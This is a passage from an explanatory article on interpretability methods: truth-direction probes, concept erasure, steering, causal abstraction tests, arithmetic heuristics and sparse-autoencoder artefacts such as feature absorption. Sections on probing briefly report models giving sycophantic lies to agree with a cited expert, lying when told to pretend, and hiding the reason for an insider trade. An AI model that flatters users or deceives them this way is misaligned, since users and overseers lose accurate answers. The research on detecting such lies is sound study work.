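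The "opposite day" exchange flipped the probe readings, but false statements in the context don't always do so. Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples before an exam question and made three of the answers wrong. Their probes scored almost the same as when all five were right. Unlike the "opposite day" exchange, these prompts contained no request for false answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

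All these studies mainly concern factual statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also built two sets of lies.

The sycophantic lies came from multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answered each question without an expert's opinion, then answered it again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. Its second answer counted as a lie if it abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert, and as honest if the expert had favoured its original answer. The model switched to the expert's answer on 8.5% of the questions.

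For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since the user then expects falsehoods, they counted false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, however, it did well on every domain. They conclude that the model contains directions ranging from fully general to specific to one domain, and that training on a single domain often misses the general ones.

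The transfer among the five kinds of truth is the stronger part of this evidence. However, Gemini, a Google model, wrote both the true and the false statements for four of the five sets, so the false ones may share traces of its writing that explain some of the transfer. The ethical examples came from an older dataset and had a different format, so transfer to and from them is harder to explain by such traces.

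The joint probe is much weaker evidence for a general direction, because it may only have added up a separate direction for each domain. Ying and colleagues suggest the same about the general directions when they discuss their steering results. The joint probe was trained on both kinds of lying, so either a general direction or such a sum could explain its success on them. Probes that were not trained on sycophancy hardly detected it.

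In expectation-inverted lying, the statements labeled "honest" are the false ones, so a direction that tracked literal truth would score 0. The joint probe scores well both there and on ordinary facts, so it cannot be tracking literal truth. It may track whether a statement is appropriate to the situation, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected of their own direction, or it may track a label that reverses from one context to another, as "rud" does. The ordinary truth probes score about 0.55, which suggests that when the model is pretending, they don't consistently track either literal truth or the user's expectations.

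A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, as described by Ying and colleagues, comes closer to testing a joint probe on domains left out of its training. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly between tasks. Together with Bürger and colleagues' results on German statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", this supports a fairly general direction for the correctness of statements. This generality doesn't extend to the two kinds of lying that Ying and colleagues studied.

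### Comparing directions by their readings

Several earlier studies had found truth directions for different tasks to be almost perpendicular and took this as a sign of separate codes. Ying and colleagues argue that the usual cosine is a poor measure here, because it gives equal weight to all the dimensions of an activation. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 200. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

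weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and two probes have the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes give almost the same readings because the activations hardly vary along the second dimension, the only one on which the probes disagree. Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, which makes them look almost opposite, but their cosine weighted by the variances is 0.98.

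Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. A probe whose readings closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also classify well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained in the new domain, so it can't be used to predict transfer before examples there have been labelled.

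It is still a useful correction, because near-perpendicular directions are not by themselves evidence of a patchwork. When Poulis and colleagues compared directions with and without instructions, for example, the drop in transfer was better evidence of a difference than the angle.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, thus seems to make the models represent this kind of lying less like ordinary falsehood. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more, though the comparison does not show that it causes the flattery. In the Qwen models, the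 change appeared only when the researchers trained the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

### Erasing directions

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues used concept erasure, which removes the information a linear probe could use to read a property. For a direction v of length 1, the basic step replaces each activation h with

h − (h · v)v,

so that nothing remains along v. Their procedure has two stages:

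1. Train a probe on all the domains together, erase its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat. Then do the same for smaller groups of domains.
2. After erasing all those shared directions, train probes on one domain at a time.

The directions from the first rounds of stage one worked in every domain. The first direction scored from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading, a test in which a model hides the reason for a trade. Most directions from stage two were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

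Probes can find several accurate truth directions at right angles even if the network represents truth only once. Suppose true statements have an average activation of (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and a probe relies only on the first number. After we erase its direction, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a new probe can use the second number. The two probes' directions are perpendicular, but both come from the same difference between the averages. Erasing the direction from one average to the other would instead have made both averages (0, 0). Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that erasing this direction removes everything a linear classifier could use. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for erasure and say they chose it because it yields several accurate directions.

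The domain-specific directions from stage two are harder to dismiss, since they work on new examples from their own domain. But each could represent a cue other than truth that happens to separate true from false in one dataset, such as a pattern in the false definitions Gemini wrote.

In a further experiment, Ying and colleagues used a more thorough method to erase one kind of truth completely, then retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, but now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of shared directions to these results and found that three to six domains shared most of the directions. They called this structure "patchwork", meaning that the codes for truth in different domains partly overlap. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model has separate rules that can contradict one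 another. Their fit is also biased towards shared directions, because it penalises a direction shared by six domains no more than one used by a single domain.

### Steering along the directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions from the two-stage procedure affect what a model says. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along one direction at a time and measured the change in

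log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The effective directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

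These effects are small, and the test favoured the domain-specific directions. All its questions were factual, as was most of the data used to fit those directions, whereas the general direction had also been fitted to sycophantic lying. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one.

How a probe is trained may also matter. Marks and Tegmark had earlier used directions learned from other data to push the activations of false statements about Spanish words towards "true". They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model becomes as confident in the false statements as in true ones). The table gives their results for Llama 2 13B.

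| Data used to find the direction | Difference between averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Plain and negated statements about cities | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Adding negated statements, which should bring the direction closer to the general one, made steering more effective here. Logistic regression, which Ying and colleagues used for their main probes, found directions that classified statements about as well but steered this model far less. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version. The weak steering along the general direction may therefore be due to how Ying and colleagues found it, and not only to how general it is.

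The last row is a reason for caution about the stronger results too. The direction for likely text steered the model nearly as well as the truth directions did, although it was a poor guide to truth on negated statements. Likelihood and truth are closely correlated in statements about Spanish words, so pushing the model towards "likely" could make it answer "true" without using a general concept of truth.

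## Testing whether one mechanism does the work

A probe can read a property perfectly in every context even if the network never uses that property. In the lamp example, the direction that gives the corrected ratio does not depend on the later layers, so the probe scores an AUROC of 1 under all three lamps even if those layers contain the patchwork, which gets surface B wrong under yellow light. The probe shows only what the later layers could compute, so an experimenter has to change the activations to find out what they actually compute.

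Deleting the lamp's value is an imprecise test of whether the network uses one mechanism, because both lamp classifiers need that value and would fail without it. An experimenter learns more by giving the network a different lamp value and checking whether its answer changes as a particular algorithm predicts.

### Swapping one variable between two runs

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The experimenter first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, names its intermediate variables, and picks the activations that might hold one of them. The test then has four steps:

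1. Run the network on one input, the base.
2. Run it on a second input, the source, and record the activations that might hold the variable.
3. Run the base again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same swap in the written algorithm and compare its answer with the network's.

The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of inputs and measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer after a swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses this standard score, called interchange intervention accuracy.

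In the lamp example, the variable to copy is the lamp's pair of values. The table gives the answers the two classifiers would produce after four swaps.

| Base run | Lamp copied in | Adjusting concept | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| B under white, signal ratio 0.67, "not red" | Blue | 0.67 ÷ 1/3 = 2, "red" | 0.67 exceeds 1/3, "red" |
| A under blue, signal ratio 0.67, "red" | White | 0.67 ÷ 1 = 0.67, "not red" | 0.67 is below 1, "not red" |
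| A under white, signal ratio 2, "red" | Yellow | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, "not red" | 2 exceeds both thresholds, "red" |
| B under white, signal ratio 0.67, "not red" | Yellow | 0.67 ÷ 3 = 0.22, "not red" | "Not red" by the white-light rule, "red" by the blue-lamp rule |

The first two swaps reverse the answer in both classifiers. The predictions for the two classifiers match for every surface as long as both runs use white or blue light, as do their ordinary answers. A patchwork could therefore score 100% when tested as an adjusting concept. These swaps show that the lamp variable affects the answer, but not whether it acts as a divisor or as a switch between two rules.

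Copying in the yellow lamp distinguishes the patchwork from the adjusting concept if the experimenter chooses a suitable base. When the patchwork falls back on its white-light rule, the two disagree only if the base's signal ratio is between 1 and 3. Under white light, surface A is in that range but surface B is not. A new lamp with a ratio of 1.1 would leave almost no range where they disagree.

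Some swaps also create states that no scene could produce. Combining A's signal under white light with the blue lamp implies a surface that reflects 120% of the long-wave light. The network has never been in such a state, so a strange answer there is weak evidence of how it normally works. The third swap avoids this problem because it combines the signal (0.6, 0.3) with the yellow lamp, a state that surface B produces under yellow light.

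The experimenter could also try to copy the corrected ratio. If the source is surface A, a network using the adjusting concept will then answer "red" for any base. But copying the finished answer would have the same effect, so this result may only mean that the experimenter has copied the answer instead of the ratio.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues write this as

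τ(Mᵢ(b)) = M*_ω(i)(δ(b)),

where M is the network, M* the algorithm, b an input and i an intervention. The functions δ, τ and ω translate inputs, states and interventions from the network to the algorithm.

In practice, a variable seldom has units to itself, so researchers have to find the directions that carry it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns a set of k directions at right angles to one another. If these are the rows of a matrix R, each of length 1, the swap replaces the base activation with

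h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

This replaces the base's values along the k directions with the source's, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. This search selects directions by their effect on the network's output, rather than by how well they separate the labels, as a linear probe does. In the lamp example, an experimenter could learn R from swaps between white and blue runs, then test the same R on swaps that involve yellow runs.

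An algorithm may also match what the network does on only some inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) measured this using 1,000 examples from a dataset of logical inferences between sentences. Two examples counted as linked if swapping in both directions gave the predicted answers, and the score was the size of the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Judging by the swaps, the network handles all the inputs in such a group with one mechanism. However, a single failed swap with any member keeps an example out of the group.

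### A mapping that fits anything

The search above can only rotate the activations before it swaps part of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered a search that can use any reversible function instead. They proved that, under a few fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, an activation that produces it. A flexible enough mapping can then in effect recognise the two inputs and select an activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. The swaps succeed because of the mapping, so their success reveals nothing about the network.

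Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable: whether the two names appear the second time in the same order as the first. They tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With a flexible mapping, the swaps succeeded almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. With a linear mapping, their success rate rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

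They also built networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compare six short lists of numbers, x₁ to x₆, and answer "true" if

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm works out each bracket and joins the results with "or". The other checks x₃ = x₄ once, then whether either of the remaining equalities holds. They always give the same answer, but the first is a small patchwork because it checks x₃ = x₄ separately in each bracket. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm, that algorithm got a near-perfect score under the linear mapping and the second scored about 0.75. When they trained a network to use the second, the first scored about 0.65. Under the flexible mapping, the two algorithms scored almost the same in both networks.

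Linear searches distinguished a patchwork from a more unified algorithm in this experiment, where the right answer was known, which is encouraging. The experiment also shows that the wrong algorithm can score 0.75. About half the swaps in this task should leave the answer unchanged, so a network that ignored every swap would still score about 0.5.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions has a practical basis, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs. But networks also apply nonlinear functions, so they could store a variable in a form that no linear mapping can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that do this when they learn to repeat sequences, but reports no known example in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues are less confident in the restriction and cite several studies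 as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. In their tests, a linear mapping sometimes gave more correct answers than the network itself, so the mapping may have learned part of the task too.

Testing the mapping on new material is a better safeguard against the mapping learning the task itself. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to learn the mapping and another to test it, even the flexible mapping failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, which showed that the mapping had learned the task itself. On the trained model, the flexible mapping still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well.

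### Different states for different inputs

A partial score does not show whether a network uses the proposed algorithm imperfectly on all inputs or perfectly on some of them. To find out, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, which it learned to do without error. They then tested seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable. This variable was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

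Up to layer 4, swaps of X, Y or Z alone had the predicted effects, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only swaps of the total worked. Between these layers, no partial sum fitted all the inputs. X + Y did better than the other two, probably because the model processes its input from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y. Swapping the total worked at every layer, but this candidate doesn't specify any intermediate steps, and Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial.

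They then allowed different algorithms for different inputs. In one illustration, a network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and otherwise adds all three at once. To fit such a combination to the real network, they assigned each candidate algorithm as many inputs as it could explain at a chosen level of accuracy, and left the rest to the trivial candidate.

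Combining candidates helped most clearly on a second task, working out the truth value of logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The task has only 64 inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap to succeed, no single candidate at layer 10 covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of two candidates covered 88%. When they required only 80% of the swaps to succeed, single candidates could cover all the inputs, and combining them brought no advantage.

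This is weaker evidence of a patchwork than it may seem. Adding a second candidate can only increase the number of inputs explained, so some gain was almost guaranteed. Pîslar and colleagues also sorted the inputs by the results of the swaps, but did not test whether the same sorting predicts the results for new inputs. The network could also have one procedure that runs faster on some inputs than on others. If it has already added X and Y by layer 7 for one sum but not for another, two algorithms will fit that layer better than one, even if every sum goes through the same steps. This explanation is compatible with Pîslar and colleagues' description of their combined models as different computational states.

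### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a more convincing case of many rules in language models that had no special training in arithmetic. They studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. To see which components affected the answer, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, the components that affected the answer accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the units there, were enough to do the arithmetic.

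Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of pattern and matched 91% of the most important units to at least one. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each unit only makes some answers a little more likely, and none calculates the answer itself.

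Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the patterns matter by switching off all the units of one type at a time. Average accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. When they chose the units separately for each sum, switching off those whose patterns applied lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic units. They found the same effect in training snapshots of Pythia from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. They found no sign that the model had first used a more general method and later replaced it with the heuristics.

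The lamp patchwork has one rule for each lamp, but the language models use several heuristics for each answer, so losing one type of heuristic removes only part of the support for an answer. Heuristics can also be precise when combined. If the unit for results between 150 and 180 acts with one that favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain. If narrow rules cover all the numbers and always combine in the same way, they could amount to a single procedure, even though no unit carries it out alone.

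The models' mistakes suggest that the actual set is less orderly. On average, more heuristic units applied to the sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined effect in favour of the correct answer was slightly weaker. Some units did not respond to sums that fitted their pattern. A procedure like carrying digits would not normally fail in this scattered way.

This result may not extend to other models or prompts. All four models read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read single digits might use other methods. Every prompt was also a bare sum, so the experiments can't show whether the same units do the adding in a physics problem, where Kumar and colleagues' example of duplicated arithmetic would apply.

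### Several mechanisms at once

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model must keep track of which name goes with which food. Earlier studies with two or three such pairs suggested that models look up the answer by position. Pie is in the second pair, so the model gives the name from that pair. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether this still holds for longer lists.

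They designed swaps for which three possible mechanisms would produce three different answers. For example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the activation at the end of the source into the base, just before the model looked up its answer.

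| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself, wherever it appears | Pie |

Without a swap, all three mechanisms give the right answer, so the model's ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them.

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers after a swap, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more there. The model mainly used the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive one when it was the first. This kind of model processes each word using only the text up to that point, so in "Tim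 loves tea", information about "tea" can't reach the earlier word "Tim", and the model needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim".

A reflexive pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the finished answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the base. If the swap had copied a finished answer, the model would have answered "cod". It did not, although it answered "cod" when they made the swap one layer later. So at the earlier layer the activation held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the base.

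They then combined the three mechanisms in one equation. It gives the item in group i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R],

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width σ changes with the position in the list, as do the weights w_lex and w_ref. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this equation's match with Gemma's averaged 0.95. Position alone, with no spread to nearby groups, scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all the groups as equally likely (0.50).

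The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. But the mixture changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler (tokens are words or parts of words), the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

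Whether a network seems to have one mechanism can therefore depend on how hard the test is. With two or three pairs, position seemed to explain everything, and the other mechanisms became visible only in longer lists. All three mechanisms contribute to the same answer, and the context changes how much each one counts, so these models don't have a separate mechanism for each kind of list. In the lamp patchwork, by contrast, only one rule operates at a time.

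### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Steering raises a further problem, because researchers often take the direction from a probe. Marks and Tegmark's steering results already suggested that this can be a poor choice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested it systematically in three language models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a continuous range of directions,

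w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is simply the difference between the averages. A smaller λ turns w away from dimensions in which examples with the same label vary a lot, because that variation makes the labels harder to tell apart.

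Pushing a model strongly along a direction can change its behaviour in many ways at once. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They did this for truthfulness and positive sentiment.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading differed from the best for steering. The best probes scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between the averages scored 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions were closer to that difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the difference's steering effect. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best directions for reading and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

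For sentiment, the best probe directions steered about as well as the difference between the averages, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than that difference. But this gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text. The study covers few concepts and calculated its directions from a formula, so the exact numbers may not apply to probes trained in other ways.

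The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing how the network uses it. Suppose unit 1 holds y + n, where y is the concept and n is unrelated variation, and unit 2 holds n alone. Examples with and without the concept differ on average only in unit 1, so the difference between the averages points along (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 removes the variation and leaves y. But if the later layers use only unit 1, the part of a push along (1, −1) that changes unit 2 has no effect on them. A push of length 1 along (1, 0) changes unit 1 by 1, while a push of the same length along (1, −1) changes it by only 0.71.

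So the finding does not show that these models have two concepts of truthfulness. But anyone who claims that a concept has one direction should say whether that direction is for reading the concept or for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker predicted roughly where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference between the averages affects behaviour, which fits the example.

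The same reasoning applies to comparisons between contexts. Suppose unit 2 holds −n instead of n in a second context. The best probe there is (1, 1), at right angles to the first probe. The first probe would output y + 2n in the second context, so it may transfer badly when n varies a lot. Yet the difference between the averages is (1, 0) in both contexts, and if the later layers use unit 1 in both, the same push changes the answer in both.

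## Fragments produced by the interpretability method

Probes and swaps start from a concept or an algorithm that the researcher chose in advance, while other methods describe whatever the network's parts respond to. These other methods may split one of the network's concepts into several features or merge several concepts into one feature, so a list of fragments isn't by itself evidence of a patchwork.

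### Two ways for a unit to respond to several things

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied single units in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier that has to distinguish about a hundred dog breeds. They found two mirrored pathways spanning three layers, one that detects dog heads facing left and one that detects dog heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed units that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

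The final unit is active for a left-facing head or a right-facing one, which looks like a patchwork. But a network that starts from pixels has to build an invariant concept from something, and single-view detectors are an obvious choice. Under the criteria from the lamp example, the answer depends on which part of the network training changes. Layers after the union receive one signal for both views, so whatever they learn to do with a left-facing head should carry over to a right-facing one. If training improved only the left-facing pathway's snout detector, recognition of right-facing heads would improve little. Some more direct connections bypass both pathways, so even the early layers don't keep the two views completely separate.

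The two pathways are also more closely related than the rules in a list of lamp rules need to be. They detect the same parts in mirrored arrangements, and the final unit aligns the two cases so that the snouts meet at the same point.

Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it strongly, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars share. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues suspect that networks use them to save space. They found a unit in one layer that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. Someone describing one of these units would report "dog or car", although the network may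 have a direction for each.

### Describing a unit by a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this kind of description. They took the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, and used photographs in which people had labelled the regions with 1,105 concepts, such as "water", "sink" or "blue". They counted a unit as active wherever its value was in its top 0.5%, and scored each description by

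overlap = (area where the unit is active and the description is true) / (area where at least one of these holds).

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. The search began with single labels and then joined them with "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten best formulas at each step. The average overlap rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels. One unit's best single label was "bullring", but its longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excluded football fields.

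Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units had the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". It detects vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for.

A missing label can produce an "or". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit responds perfectly to vertical rails and is active over 300 pixels, 100 each in cradles, buses and fire escapes. Each kind of object covers 200 pixels. The label "cradle" alone has an overlap of 0.25 (100/400). "Cradle or bus" has an overlap of 0.4 (200/500), and all three labels together have 0.5 (300/600). The score doubles as labels are added, even though the unit detects only vertical rails. As with "grue", the "or" comes from the vocabulary, which here has no label for vertical rails.

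Overlap was also almost certain to increase, because a search that allows up to ten labels can always return just one. The final score of 0.099 means the formulas leave out most of what the units respond to, or include much that they don't respond to.

Some formulas probably do describe rules that a network uses. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and described its units using words and parts of speech. One unit that favours "contradiction" is active when "man" appears in the first sentence but not the second. The better a formula fitted a unit in this model, the less accurate the model was when the unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas conclude that the units in the sentence model that were easiest to explain had learned shallow cues.

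### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

If networks spread concepts over many units, a better method would look for directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually call the items in the dictionary features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes how active each feature is, and then rebuilds x from the features' directions:

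f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ turns negative values into zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features. S is often the sum of the feature activations, with every direction fixed at length 1 so that the autoencoder can't shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions.

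The method is attractive because it needs no labels, but its penalty can favour a dictionary that splits the network's own variables across several features. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features and uses two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine and uses only one. If the colour and the shape each add a vector of length 1, at right angles, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the six-feature dictionary. With the nine-feature dictionary it is √2, or about 1.41, because the single "blue square" vector runs along the diagonal. The larger dictionary rebuilds the activation just as well. A researcher who read it literally would conclude that the network has no concept of blue, only separate detectors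 for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example that Bricken and others reported in 2023, in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for its letters, its digits and ordinary text encoded in base64.

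### A concept with holes in it

A related fault is harder to notice. Suppose a language model's activation has one number for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". "Sun" has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with S. A faithful dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71).

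| Word | Activation | Faithful dictionary | Other dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | (1, 0) | Features at 1 and 0, penalty 1 | Features at 1 and 0, penalty 1 |
| Short | (1, 1) | Features at 1 and 1, penalty 2 | Features at 0 and 1.41, penalty 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. If a quarter of all inputs start with S and a twentieth are the word "short", the average penalty is 0.30 for the faithful dictionary and 0.27 for the other, so training favors the second. Its first feature seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". The model itself represents the letter the same way in both words, since the first number in the activation is 1 for each.

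Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this "feature absorption", because the specific feature absorbs the general one. They trained autoencoders on artificial activations with four known properties, present at these same rates of 25% and 5%. The autoencoder recovered all four when the properties occurred independently, but it produced the hole when one property occurred only with another, as "short" does with "starts with S".

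They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using published autoencoders. One feature detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines the share of correct cases a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. This feature did not respond to "short", but a separate feature for the word "short" did. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's direction was. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction.

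Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was using the general direction for "short" too, and the exception existed only in the dictionary. This is good evidence, but although the probe had learned from many words, the detailed causal test covered only "short".

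Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, and they found no size or sparsity that removed it. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is only weakly active.

They also found ordinary splitting, such as one feature for tokens starting with an uppercase L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. The model may well treat the two differently somewhere, since it has to write capitals in the right places. The split alone doesn't show whether the model also has a shared representation of the letter.

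### Dictionaries that disagree

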